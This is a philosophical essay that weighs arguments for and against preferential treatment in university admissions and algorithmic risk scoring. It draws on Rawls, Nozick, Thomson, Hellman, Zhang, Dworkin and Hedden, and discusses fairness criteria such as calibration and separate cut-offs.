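In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set out principles for a society's main institutions and ranked them. Equal basic liberties come first. Fair equality of opportunity comes second and requires that people with similar talents and ambitions have similar prospects whatever their family background. The difference principle comes last and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group.

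If Carmen is as talented as John and her grades are lower because of her schooling, she has not had fair equality of opportunity, and premise 2 holds. Whether a lower cut-off is the right remedy is less clear. Rawls hardly mentioned affirmative action in print. The Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman, whom Taylor quotes, reports that Rawls said in lectures that preferential treatment may be a proper corrective for the present effects of past discrimination. This assumed that the preferential treatment was temporary, and Rawls thought that in a just society it would be incompatible with fair equality of opportunity.

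Taylor argues that Rawls's theory is more restrictive than this. Adapting a list of Nagel's, Taylor distinguishes five kinds of policy, from weakest to strongest:

- banning discrimination
- actively monitoring selectors and training them to be impartial
- giving disadvantaged groups extra tutoring, mentoring or money before they compete
- giving them bonus points in the selection itself
- reserving places for them

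Under Rawls's theory, a just society would ban discrimination and, in special circumstances, might monitor selectors. In an unjust society, the theory also allows extra support before selection, although this treats people differently by race or sex. Without that support, the state could not tackle the disadvantages left by discrimination. Any such exception must be temporary, help bring about a just society and respect the spirit of the principle it suspends. The last condition rules out some effective policies, such as executing people who discriminate, even if that might establish equal opportunity within a few years.

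According to Taylor, bonus points and reserved places almost always fail this condition too, because Rawls treats opportunity as a matter of pure procedural justice. Any result of a fair competition is fair, and no independent standard determines how many places a group should have. A committee deciding whether 4, 7 or 15 points out of 100 make up for discrimination, poor schools and a lack of role models would therefore need to know how a fair competition would have turned out. It could find out only by holding one, and then the points would be unnecessary.

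Proportional representation does not solve the problem. Jews make up 2% of the American population and 5% of university faculty, despite a long history of persecution, and Taylor calls it absurd to attribute this overrepresentation to unfair advantages. In the 2006–7 season, 21% of players in the National Basketball Association were white, compared with 66% of the population, although white children usually have better sports facilities.

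Perhaps a rough idea of the fair result is enough. Taylor considers this reply and describes the risk it involves. Let x be a group's current share of places, and suppose that its share in a fair world follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If a quota raises the share from x to m, the result is further from the fair share than before whenever the fair share lies below the midpoint of x and m. This happens with probability

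α = Φ(−(m − x)/(2s)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If a group holds 5% of places, the best guess for a fair world is 12% and s is 3 percentage points, α is about 12%. If s is 7 points, α is 31%. Taylor thinks that such a risk usually settles the matter, because a state that causes injustice does worse than one that fails to remove it, much as it is better to free the guilty than to punish the innocent.

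Taylor makes an exception for cases like firefighting. Women's share of the profession is clearly far below what it would be in a fair world, and two decades of milder measures have not ended harassment. A small, temporary quota could bring in enough women to change the culture of fire stations, after which the milder measures would work.

Under the formula, small steps are justified in more cases than Taylor accepts. With the first set of figures, raising the share from 5% to 7% moves it away from the fair level only if that level is below 6%, which has a probability of about 2%. Giving no bonus points is also a choice of number, and on these figures it is probably worse than giving a small number. A public university with a single cut-off actively distributes places by that rule, so it does more than fail to prevent an injustice. Taylor's case then rests on the expectation that support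 before selection will eventually make the competition fair. Taylor would pursue this "no matter how long it takes", but it would do little for people applying this year.

Other writers reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. In a Tanner Lecture, Amy Gutmann argues that fairness, not colour-blindness, is a fundamental principle of justice for American society, and that fairness does not always require colour-blind hiring or admissions. *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* argues that systemic racism has so distorted ideas of merit that strong preferences are needed to make the procedure just. If that is right, the lower cut-off corrects an unfair competition. But this argument works best where the predicted grade understates what minority students can do, and correcting an inaccurate prediction is not preferential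 treatment in the sense used here. Where the prediction is accurate, Taylor's question about the right number of points remains.

The difference principle gives the university little direct guidance. It judges a society's institutions together, and few members of the worst-off economic group apply to selective universities. That group might still gain if more graduates went to work among them, as in Nagel's example of the physicians. In a just society, however, Rawls would not let that gain override fair opportunity. Richard Arneson, whom Taylor also quotes, doubts that access to satisfying jobs should trump every other value "no matter what the social cost". If Arneson is right, a society could favour a lower cut-off partly because the people admitted under it would earn more. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* rejects Arneson's criticisms.

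### Entitlement and the repair of past wrongs

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known libertarian rejection of premise 1. On Nozick's entitlement theory, a distribution is just, however unequal, if people acquired their holdings justly or received them through voluntary transfers from others who were entitled to them. A private university could then use two cut-offs, one cut-off or a lottery, provided it kept its promises to donors and applicants, but the theory would not require it to give preferential treatment. Taylor notes that some libertarians go further and regard laws against discrimination as violations of employers' and landlords' property rights.

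Nozick's theory could support preferential treatment in one way, because it also requires society to rectify holdings that came from theft, fraud or enslavement, and the history of American racial inequality includes many such wrongs. Compensation on this basis is a form of corrective justice, which concerns who wronged whom and how the wrongdoer can make it good. It does not need premise 1, because compensation is owed whatever the overall distribution looks like.

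Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring as compensation in 1973, the same year as Nagel's article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* traces the growth of the philosophical literature on the subject to these two papers. Thomson discussed cases in which the candidates were equally qualified, but suggested that the argument could extend further. Rawls's book had not explained how to compensate victims of injustice. Allen, in *Rawlsian Affirmative Action*, tries to do so by asking what remedies people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

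If Carmen's state illegally underfunded her school, corrective justice gives her a claim against the state, and a place at the state's university might be part of the remedy. Her claim depends on what happened to her, so a white applicant from the same school has an equally good claim, while a minority applicant who suffered no such wrong has no claim of this kind. The claim also ends once the wrong has been remedied, even if a gap between the groups remains.

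Kershnar (2004) argues that slavery cannot justify claims to compensation today because its victims and perpetrators are long dead. That objection does not apply to wrongs that living applicants have suffered, such as segregated housing or discrimination against their parents that left the applicants poorer. University places are nevertheless an odd form of compensation, because they go to the group members who come closest to qualifying, who are often not those whom injustice harmed most. Eidelson cites Anderson's remark that cash payments to every member of the group would compensate more accurately.

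### Compounding an earlier injustice

Past wrongs could also matter for reasons other than compensation. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if they did not commit it and have already done their part to repair it. An employer or lender compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and so adds to the harm.

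In Hellman's clearest example, a life insurer that prices accurately charges Amy more because her partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. The abuse therefore harms her financially as well as putting her in danger. In another example, Aliyah attended a school that was poor because funds were divided unjustly, and an employer rejects her for her weak skills. Hellman holds the employer partly responsible, even though it reacts to her skills and not to the injustice behind them, because it chose its criteria knowing that schooling was unjust.

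In both cases the prediction may be perfectly accurate. Hellman distinguishes injustices that distort data, such as biased performance reviews, from those that create real differences, such as unequal schooling. Better data collection removes only the distortions, so an algorithm can end up relying more precisely on differences that injustice created. Because algorithms use so much data in so many decisions, they may also compound injustice on a larger scale than before.

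This gives the university a pro tanto reason not to hold Carmen's predicted grade against her to the extent that unjust schooling lowered it. That reason would support a lower cut-off for people in her position, but not for a minority applicant whose grades were unaffected by injustice. The university may not be able to tell such applicants apart, however.

Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Amy and Aliyah are already badly off through no fault of their own, and most people think it worse to impose a further burden on someone in that position. This concern would be just as strong if an accident or illness were the cause. Eidelson argues that part of the remaining objection is to the message an insurer sends when it treats abuse as just another variable, as if it were acceptable. To isolate that message, Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa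 who has suffered little racial injustice but is rejected because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications. The rejection does not worsen any earlier injustice to this candidate, yet it seems objectionable in the same way.

The immigrant's case shows that a decision can send an objectionable message without compounding an injustice, but not that compounding makes no moral difference when it occurs. A better test would compare two applicants with equally low grades and equally poor prospects, one from a school that the state unjustly underfunded and the other from a school that a flood destroyed. Hellman's principle gives the university an additional reason to help the first applicant, whereas Eidelson's account does not, apart from any message the decision sends. People who would treat the two alike have reason to side with Eidelson. People who would favour the first may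 be imagining a state university, which might owe that applicant compensation on the state's behalf.

Eidelson's own case for preferential treatment is forward-looking. Inequality that follows a visible characteristic such as race does more harm than equally large inequality that does not. Employers use the characteristic as a rough guide to ability, and people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, which makes the guide more accurate. Segregation concentrates the damage because neighbours and relatives share the same weak connections to jobs. Stigma leads the rest of society to see the results as normal. Accurate selection by merit keeps this pattern going, and selection by predicted merit strengthens it, because disadvantaged people who would perform well tend to look less promising beforehand. They are therefore even scarcer among the "best bets" than among the best performers.

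This supports both premises, since on this account a rule should be judged by its effects and the existing pattern is harmful and unjust. The argument does not depend on history, because the pattern would be equally harmful if it had come about innocently. It gives the university a pro tanto reason for a lower cut-off, but it gives Carmen no personal claim to one. She should benefit because admitting people like her weakens the pattern. The reason would disappear if a lenient rule made things worse, as in Eidelson's example of a bank that relaxes its lending criteria and leaves many new borrowers bankrupt.

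Hellman replies that such patterns are harmful but do not fully explain why these predictions seem wrong, because individuals also have reason not to compound injustice.

### Zhang's case for lower risk scores

The most direct claim that equality requires an algorithm to give preferential treatment comes from criminal justice. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, discusses tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again if released before trial. One of them, the Public Safety Assessment, was then used in at least parts of 22 American states. Zhang concludes that fairness requires courts that use such tools to lower the risk scores of Black defendants or hold those defendants to a more lenient threshold, but adds that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still.

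The argument starts from Anderson's theory of relational equality, which holds that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, without some dominating, exploiting or excluding others. To do so, everyone needs certain basic capabilities. As human beings, they need food, shelter, health care and safety. As participants in the economy, they need an adequate education and a free choice of occupation. As citizens, they need political rights and freedom from stigma. The list is limited to what people need to deal with others as equals. In the United States, that includes a working command of English, but not a doctorate in English or skill at cards.

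Zhang then argues that detention damages all three kinds of capability. Detention, which can last from 5 to 200 days, exposes people to assault and disease, and the suicide rate in jail is high. They can lose their jobs, and they plead guilty almost three times as fast as other defendants, which usually leaves them with a conviction that makes it harder to find work. They keep the right to vote but often cannot get a registration form or a ballot.

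The argument so far applies to every defendant, but the next step concerns neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail. Majority-Black neighbourhoods have disproportionately high incarceration rates, which Zhang attributes to unjust housing, schooling and policing. Each further detention there adds to a burden on the whole community. Children lose contact with their parents, churches and neighbourhood associations lose the members who hold them together, and residents lose the contacts through which they find work. Zhang cites research that finds higher rates of mental illness in such neighbourhoods even among people who have never been to prison. Each detention also strengthens the public association of Blackness with crime.

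Black communities would therefore suffer more harm even if the error rates were equal, with 20% of harmless defendants in each group going to jail. Zhang infers that a fair algorithm must detain fewer Black defendants, even if this makes it less accurate. On this view, even an algorithm with perfect foresight should release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor crimes, so removing the effects of biased policing from the arrest data would not be enough.

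One objection to that conclusion is that more people will become victims of crime. One of Zhang's answers is that detention also causes crime. A 2013 study found that detaining low- and moderate-risk defendants for even a few days was strongly correlated with more crime later. A 2018 study followed defendants for two years and found that, after controls for their initial risk, those detained for at least three days were more likely to be arrested again than those released sooner. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2020) uses evidence from Philadelphia to explore a related process, in which disadvantage accumulates among people the state considers high-risk. Releasing more defendants could therefore make some crime happen sooner without adding to the total.

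Zhang also answers that relational equality itself limits how lenient the rule can be. Crime by released defendants counts against the lenient rule if it seriously affects other people's safety, which is a basic capability. Zhang thinks this rarely happens, because most offences by people on release are minor. In Washington, D.C., 1% of released defendants committed a violent offence. Zhang leaves any further balancing of fairness and safety to local democratic decisions.

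Neither answer fully meets the objection. If detention causes crime, that is a reason to release more low-risk defendants of every race, and it favours a special threshold for Black defendants only if the effect is stronger among them. The Washington figure covers people whom the courts chose to release, so the additional people released under a lenient rule would probably be more dangerous. If 4% of 500 such defendants committed violent offences, there would be 20 offences instead of the 5 that the Washington rate implies. Many of the victims would live in the neighbourhoods that Zhang wants to protect. Zhang's limit on serious harm deals with the worst cases, and a court could respect it by not applying the lenient threshold to defendants with a high risk of violence. But Zhang leaves the final balance to local voters, and so in effect defends a pro tanto requirement of fairness, which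 does not establish that justice requires lower scores all things considered.

Race is also an imperfect guide to the harm Zhang describes. Jailing a Black defendant from a low-crime suburb does not break up an already weakened neighbourhood, while jailing a white defendant from a heavily policed district may. Zhang accepts that the details should depend on each city's incarceration rates and that other communities might qualify. A threshold based on the defendant's neighbourhood would fit this part of the argument better. The part about stigma does concern race. Jailing fewer Black people would weaken the association between Black people and crime. But if officials release Black defendants at a higher predicted risk, those released will probably be arrested again more often than their white counterparts, which could strengthen the stereotype.

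Mayson (2019) argues more generally, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, that adjusting algorithms to make their predictions equal across races is at best superficial, because any prediction projects past inequality into the future. A court that lowered defendants' risk scores would also conceal what it knew about their risk. It could avoid that by keeping the scores and changing the threshold for detention, which Zhang's argument equally allows.

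Zhang's argument does not depend on premise 1 as stated. Suppose a county paid detained defendants enough to compensate for their lost wages and suffering. A measure of how outcomes are distributed might then show no gap between the groups. Zhang would still object, because detained people could not easily vote, their neighbourhoods would still lose members, and others would still look down on them. For Zhang, detention is unjust because of how it affects people's standing in relation to one another. Money and other outcomes matter to the extent that people need them to live as equals. Once everyone has the basic capabilities, this reason for preferential treatment no longer applies, however unequal incomes remain.

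This argument does not carry over easily to the university, because jail takes away basic capabilities, while a student rejected by one selective university can usually still get an adequate education and choose an occupation. A relational egalitarian who wants to require the lower cut-off would need to argue from integration, as Anderson does in defending affirmative action. If few doctors, judges and managers come from a minority, others may continue to regard its members as inferior, and a university that trains people for these professions has some influence over who enters them.

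## Whether preferential treatment wrongs the people turned down

Even if justice counts in favour of a lower cut-off for Carmen, John loses a place that he would have had under a single cut-off. He would probably say that the university has discriminated against him. Premise 5 fails if his claim to that place is stronger than the case for the lower cut-off.

"Discrimination" has a descriptive sense and a moral one. In the descriptive sense, discriminating means treating people differently because they belong to a socially important group, such as a race or a sex. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, summarises Eidelson's more exact definition, on which discriminating against someone on the basis of a trait means treating them worse than some other person, real or imagined, because they are perceived to have the trait. A director who auditions only Black actors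 to play Martin Luther King discriminates in the descriptive sense, and few people object. In the moral sense, discrimination wrongs the person who suffers it.

Preferential treatment is discrimination in the descriptive sense almost by definition. The university would have admitted John with the same record if he had belonged to the minority. Virginia Black thought that such treatment was therefore unjust. In a 1974 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action*, she argues that if it is unjust to fire people because of their race or sex, it is equally unjust to hire them for that reason, since hiring one applicant for their colour means passing over another for theirs. She is right that the applicant passed over is discriminated against in the descriptive sense. But the hiring and the firing are equally unjust only if the use of colour is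 itself what makes the firing wrong, and on most philosophical accounts something else makes it wrong.

### What could make the rejection a wrong

Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) traces the wrong to a failure to respect someone as a person. A decision-maker can fail by giving a person's interests less weight than other people's, or by ignoring what that person has made of their life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view allows generalisations about race or sex as long as the decision-maker also considers the choices that set an individual apart from the group. A university that reads John's whole application, takes his interests as seriously as Carmen's and admits her for the sake of integration does not disrespect him. It would disrespect him if it took his race as proof of a privileged upbringing and disregarded his account of working nights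 to support his family.

Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth from a position of power over them. Whether an act demeans depends on the group's history and current standing, whatever the decision-maker intends. Ordering Black passengers to the back of a bus demeans them, but assigning those seats alphabetically does not. Few people would take a lower cut-off for a minority to mean that white applicants are inferior, so on this account the university does not wrong John. It could wrong a rejected applicant from another minority that universities once kept out. Some people might also take the lower cut-off as a comment on Carmen's ability, but then the rule would demean her, not John.

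Hellman's account leaves out John's material loss. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, separates allocative harms, such as lost income, from representational harms, such as stereotypes that mark a group as inferior, and argues that a theory of equality needs to cover both. John suffers an allocative harm of $20,000 a year, which is relevant even though the decision does not insult him.

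Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) argues that discrimination is wrong when and because it harms people, and that harm to the badly off counts for more. The verdict on John's loss then depends, as under the priority view, on how much extra weight Carmen's gain gets because her income is lower. It also depends on what John's position is compared with. He is worse off than he would be under a single cut-off, but perhaps no worse off than he would be in a society whose schools were just, where more minority applicants would have outranked him.

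John has a more promising complaint under the account Sophia Moreau set out in a 2010 article. She holds that people are entitled to "deliberative freedoms", meaning freedom to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as race as drawbacks. A Black family that has to ask which neighbourhoods will accept them before choosing a home lacks this freedom. John also has to allow for his race when he decides where to apply, but this is one kind of decision, and Carmen may have to allow for hers in many. If people are entitled to this freedom in each important decision, the university infringes John's entitlement. If they are entitled to a fair share of it overall, the rule may make the two applicants' shares more equal.

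John might also call the rule arbitrary, because race has nothing to do with academic promise. That would be a good objection if the university wanted only to predict grades, but it also wants to reduce a gap between racial groups, and race is relevant to that. Even if the rule were arbitrary, that alone might not wrong him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose algorithm learns, from a few chance cases, to associate the name Jamila with default. Creel and Hellman argue that such a pointless criterion is not a moral problem in itself, but can become one if all lenders use the same data and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. By that standard, whether an arbitrary rule wrongs John depends largely on whether he can still go to a comparable university.

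Some technical methods are more open to the charge of wronging the people they turn down. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2023) examines a procedure by Hardt, Price and Srebro that gives groups equal error rates. Where separate cut-offs cannot achieve this, the procedure uses a lottery to decide which members of one group within a band of scores get the favourable decision. Two people in the same group with the same record can then get different decisions. If the algorithm diagnoses a disease, making it less accurate for the group it serves better is levelling down, because it helps nobody. University admissions differ when places are limited, because another applicant gets the place that one loses.

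### The complaint from merit

None of these accounts gives any special status to John's higher predicted grade, and he may feel that they miss the point. His complaint, at its strongest, has four steps:

- A university should treat like applicants alike.
- Applicants are alike, for a university's purposes, if they have the same predicted grade.
- John did not cause the inequality that the university wants to reduce.
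- The rule nevertheless makes him bear the cost of reducing it.

The first step is open to question, because fairness sometimes requires people to ignore real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where staff scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are far more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Many people think this is fairer than searching only the high-risk passengers.

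Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about DeFunis's case in the 1970s, distinguished two rights that John might have in mind. A right to equal treatment is a right to the same share as everyone else, as with votes in an election. A right to treatment as an equal is a right to the same concern and respect when someone decides who gets what. Suppose two children have the same disease, which is killing one and only making the other uncomfortable. A parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine gives them equal treatment but does not treat them as equals. Dworkin thought that nobody has a right to equal treatment in university admissions, but that John has a right to have his interests weighed as seriously as Carmen's. The university can respect that right and still reject him.

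A segregated university could offer the same defence, claiming that it had weighed Black applicants' interests and found that excluding them did more good overall. Dworkin answered that this calculation succeeds only if it counts "external preferences", meaning people's wishes about how others should fare, including prejudiced people's wish that Black applicants do badly. A policy that depends on such wishes does not treat its victims as equals. A preferential rule can be justified by its expected results without counting such wishes. Yu and Cheung (2017), in *Rethinking the Dworkinian Forward-Looking Approach*, stress that for Dworkin the suffering of earlier generations under slavery was not a sufficient reason to prefer Black applicants now, and question whether this forward-looking defence is compatible with fairness. The defence does leave John's treatment dependent on the policy's expected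 results, however good his record.

Equal concern can even lead directly to unequal cut-offs. Robert Long, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that decision-makers should value the cost of errors equally for each group, and should therefore set different thresholds where an error costs one group more. A simple calculation, which leaves aside the limit on places, illustrates the idea. Let p be the probability that an applicant would graduate, B the loss if the university rejects someone who would have graduated, and C the loss if it admits someone who fails. The expected loss from rejecting an applicant is pB and the expected loss from admitting them is (1 − p)C, so the university should admit whenever

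p > C/(B + C).

Suppose C is 2 for everybody. If B is 1 for John, who has other good offers, and 1.5 for Carmen, who has none, his cut-off is 67% and hers is 57%. Both numbers come from one formula, so in that respect the university treats like cases alike. But B depends on a person's alternatives, and race is only a rough guide to those. A white applicant with no other offers could fairly ask why the university used John's figure for him.

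### Usefulness and desert

The second step in John's complaint is that applicants with the same predicted grades are alike in the relevant respect. But if biased marking takes five points off each minority applicant's score, minority applicants must earn 75 to meet a cut-off of 70. Weerts and colleagues argue that even formal equality of opportunity, which requires selectors to judge people only on relevant criteria, may then call for separate cut-offs. They add that this works only if the bias follows the same pattern throughout the group. In that case, the lower cut-off for minority applicants corrects a measurement error, and John has no grounds for complaint.

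Where predictions are accurate, the disagreement is about what they entitle people to. Kong explains that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, distinguish a narrow view of equal opportunity, on which people with similar qualifications should have similar chances, from a middle view, on which decision-makers should discount differences in qualifications that stem from past injustice. John relies on the narrow view. Kong objects that this view does not settle what "similarly qualified" means and ignores how people came by their qualifications.

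Kasy and Abebe's definition of merit, as whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, suggests a more basic objection. John's higher predicted grade means he would be more useful to a university that wants high grades, but being useful to someone does not normally give a person a claim on them. Dworkin similarly argued that quick hands count as merit in a surgeon only because they help patients, and that a doctor's race would count for the same reason if it helped to serve patients whom others neglect.

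That argument shows that being useful to an employer is not enough to give someone a claim to a job. A shop with prejudiced customers may earn more by employing white sales staff. Whiteness then adds to merit in Kasy and Abebe's sense, but nobody who opposes discrimination thinks this gives white applicants a right to the jobs. Meritocrats, who think justice requires selection by merit, need a narrower definition of merit. They can say that skill and effort give applicants a claim, but customers' prejudices do not.

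David Miller and Thomas Mulligan defend views of this kind. In Miller's *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), people deserve rewards in proportion to what they contribute. Good jobs let people contribute more and pay them for it, so the best candidate, if passed over, receives less than their work in the job would have deserved. Mulligan's *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018) combines selection by merit with a demand for equal opportunity, so on his view the way to remedy bad schools is to improve them.

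Neither view implies that people deserve the upbringing that made them competent. The fastest sprinter deserves the medal even if she had a better coach than her rivals. If the athletics federation unfairly denied a rival a coach, that rival has a complaint against the federation, but taking the winner's medal would be an odd way to settle it. Competence can therefore give someone a claim even if it is unjustly distributed, so premise 2 does not defeat John's complaint.

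The comparison helps John less than it helps someone who has already done the work, because the sprinter has run the race, while John's predicted grade is an average of what people with similar features have achieved. Part of it may reflect his own marks, which he can say he earned. Another part may reflect his age, his neighbourhood or the type of school he attended, and the success of other people from his neighbourhood does not make him deserve a place. The better an algorithm uses such features, the more a claim based on predicted merit can differ from one based on desert.

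Patients and customers have their own reasons to care about competence. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two surgeons, one with complications in 4% of operations and the other in 5%. At 300 operations a year, hiring the second means three more patients with complications each year. That is a serious reason against lowering the cut-off for surgeons. It is a much weaker reason against lowering it for first-year students, who will have years of training and examinations before anyone relies on them. The better surgeon can mention the extra complications in his appeal, but they do not make the hospital's decision a wrong to him, because the reason comes from the patients' interests.

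Most people probably share some of John's reaction. *Justice in preferential hiring* (1991) reports studies in which men and women judged hypothetical selections that favoured a candidate by sex or ethnic origin. Both considered these selections unfair, and more so the further the successful candidate's merit fell below the rejected candidate's. These findings fit the idea that a small difference in merit gives the rejected candidate a weak complaint and a large difference a stronger one, although opinions about imagined cases cannot show that preferential treatment is wrong.

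### Why John should pay

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Preferential Hiring* (1973) addresses the rest of the complaint and concedes a good deal to people like John. Thomson supposes that applicants for posts at publicly supported universities have a right to an equal chance of getting them. Such a post belongs to the community, which fills it through the hiring officer. But the community owes amends to Black people and women for the wrongs it has done them, and this debt can override other applicants' right to an equal chance. Thomson thinks the community takes that chance from the young white man so that it can make amends, and that he is not making amends himself.

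Thomson argues that the loss does not fall on the rejected white man entirely by accident, because he has probably profited from the wrong, though he may have done nothing wrong himself. Some white men gained directly when employers excluded their competitors. Others at least had the confidence that comes from belonging to a community that recognises their rights as a matter of course.

This answer is weakest for people who benefited least from past discrimination. A recent immigrant from a poor European country may have gained little from American discrimination. Senior professors who got their posts when few women or Black people could compete gained a great deal, yet they lose nothing under the rule. Cohen, in *Why Race Preference Is Wrong and Bad*, argues that people are owed compensation for an injury, not for their skin colour. If so, it is hard to see why skin colour should determine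 who bears the burden of compensating them.

A comparison with a fair competition strengthens Thomson's answer. Suppose the university has 100 places, and that if schools had been just, another 12 minority applicants would have ranked above the applicants now at the bottom of the list. If John now ranks 95th, he would have ranked 107th and missed out anyway, but if he ranks 80th, he would have kept his place. A rule that admits 12 extra minority applicants turns away those who now rank 89th to 100th, who on these assumptions are exactly the people who owe their places to the injustice. They lose an advantage they received innocently, much as the innocent buyer of a stolen painting may have to give it back.

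Taylor's criticism of bonus points shows that nobody knows the real number, and using the wrong one would displace people who would have won their places fairly. Thomson's main cases also involve equally qualified candidates, whereas John has a better predicted grade than Carmen. John can accept everything Thomson says about equal candidates and still hold that merit gives him more than an equal chance.

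His complaint is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but he still has one. He can reasonably expect the university to consider him seriously, to keep the difference in cut-offs no larger than its purpose requires, and to be able to show that somebody benefits. If it does these things, his remaining claim rests mainly on the part of his record that he earned. That claim is strongest where the difference in merit is large, and it can outweigh a weak case for the rule.

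### Whether a score must mean the same for each group

While the objections so far have concerned the university's decision, Hedden's argument concerns the scores behind it. He begins with an imaginary case in which nobody could suspect unfairness. Forty people each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly split between two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. An algorithm uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. If the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, the results are as follows.

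| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| Correct predictions of heads, as a share of all predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| "Heads" people with a prediction of tails | 10% | 40% |
| "Tails" people with a prediction of heads | 30% | 40% |

The algorithm uses the best possible evidence and ignores which room people are in. It nevertheless breaks demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity, although heads are equally common in the two rooms. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. The only standard criterion his argument does not rule out is calibration within groups, which requires that among people with a score of, say, 60%, 60% of each group turn out positive. Hedden argues that if a score of 60% meant a 60% chance for one group and a 50%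 chance for another, relying on it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

John might use this argument to defend a single cut-off, but predictive parity, the economists' test for prejudice, which he would probably also want to cite, fails in the coin case. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that a single cut-off generally breaks predictive parity even if every score equals the true probability. The decision rules that the paper finds do satisfy the criterion use both the score and the person's group. A university that insisted on predictive parity might therefore have to give up the single cut-off too.

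Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The label on a coin describes only that coin, whereas a prediction about a person normally comes from data about similar people. Hertweck and her co-authors consider this difference morally important, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. The reply limits what the coin case can prove, but it does not by itself show which further criteria matter.

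Lippert-Rasmussen attacks calibration more directly in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for a kind of job that past sexism has kept women out of, so that 180 of the men but only 20 of the women have the necessary experience. A hiring panel correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, whatever their sex. It declares 194 men qualified, of whom 162 (84%) really are, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) really are. A verdict of "qualified" is therefore much more likely to be correct for a man than for a woman, yet swapping the names on applications would reveal no bias.

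The panel turns down 306 men, of whom only 18 are qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that any complaint from the unqualified men would carry little weight and would compete with the complaint of the qualified women, whose chances would fall if the panel made its verdicts equally reliable for both sexes. Even if the panel gave every man five extra points, its verdicts might still be more reliable for men, and it would be absurd for men to cite this as bias against them. He sees no good reason to judge courts differently from employers. He infers that unequal calibration need not be unfair when it results from different rates of qualification. He does not claim that courts should adjust their scores, because crime prevention and political legitimacy also matter.

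Hedden could accept most of this. The panel gives a yes-or-no verdict, and Hedden denies that fairness requires such predictions to be equally reliable for each group. Calibration applies to probabilities. But if the panel announced calibrated probabilities based only on its own verdict and the applicant's sex, it would have to give a man it thought qualified an 84% chance of being qualified, and a woman who had impressed it equally a 27% chance. When calibration conflicts with ignoring group membership in this way, Hedden is inclined to keep calibration.

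If minority students have tended to get lower university grades than white students with the same school record, a calibrated algorithm may predict 66 for Carmen and 70 for a white applicant with an identical application. Her score is then accurate, but lower because of her race. Cut-offs of 66 for minority applicants and 70 for white applicants would only give identical applications the same result, and it would be hard to call that discrimination against John in either sense of the word.

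### One person in many groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions whether calibration fixes the meaning of an individual's score. In Hu's example, an algorithm is calibrated by race and by age. Among people who score 8 out of 10, 80% of each of these groups turn out positive: white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But the figure is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. A 20-year-old white woman's score of 8 could therefore mean 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on the group one puts her in.

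Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A decision-maker can use calibration by race to interpret an individual's score only if race is the right class for that individual, and defenders of calibration have not shown that it is. Calibrating for more groups helps, but an imperfect algorithm cannot be calibrated for every group, because one could always define a group of the people it gets wrong. Hu concludes that the usual argument for calibration does not establish that it secures fairness to individuals.

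Hu also thinks it does not help to say that a miscalibrated score is unfair to people "in virtue of" their group membership. An official who acts on a score alone is not treating the person scored as a woman, a white person or a 20-year-old. Showing that someone's group explains how the algorithm treated them requires facts about how the algorithm works and the society around it, as well as the statistics.

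Hu leaves open that other arguments may support calibration, and a modest one still holds. If a university knows that its scores are ten points too high for a certain group, it knows of an error it could remove. That error matters even if nobody can say what each individual's perfectly accurate score would be.

### Altered scores and separate cut-offs

A university can favour minority applicants such as Carmen in two ways. It can add d points to their scores and apply one cut-off t to everybody, or it can leave the scores alone and lower the minority cut-off to t − d. The first method admits a minority applicant with original score s when s + d ≥ t, and the second when s ≥ t − d, which is the same condition. With a cut-off of 70 and a ten-point preference, both methods admit minority applicants who score 60 and reject John, a non-minority applicant who scores 69. Since the outcomes are the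 same, they cannot make one method fairer to him than the other.

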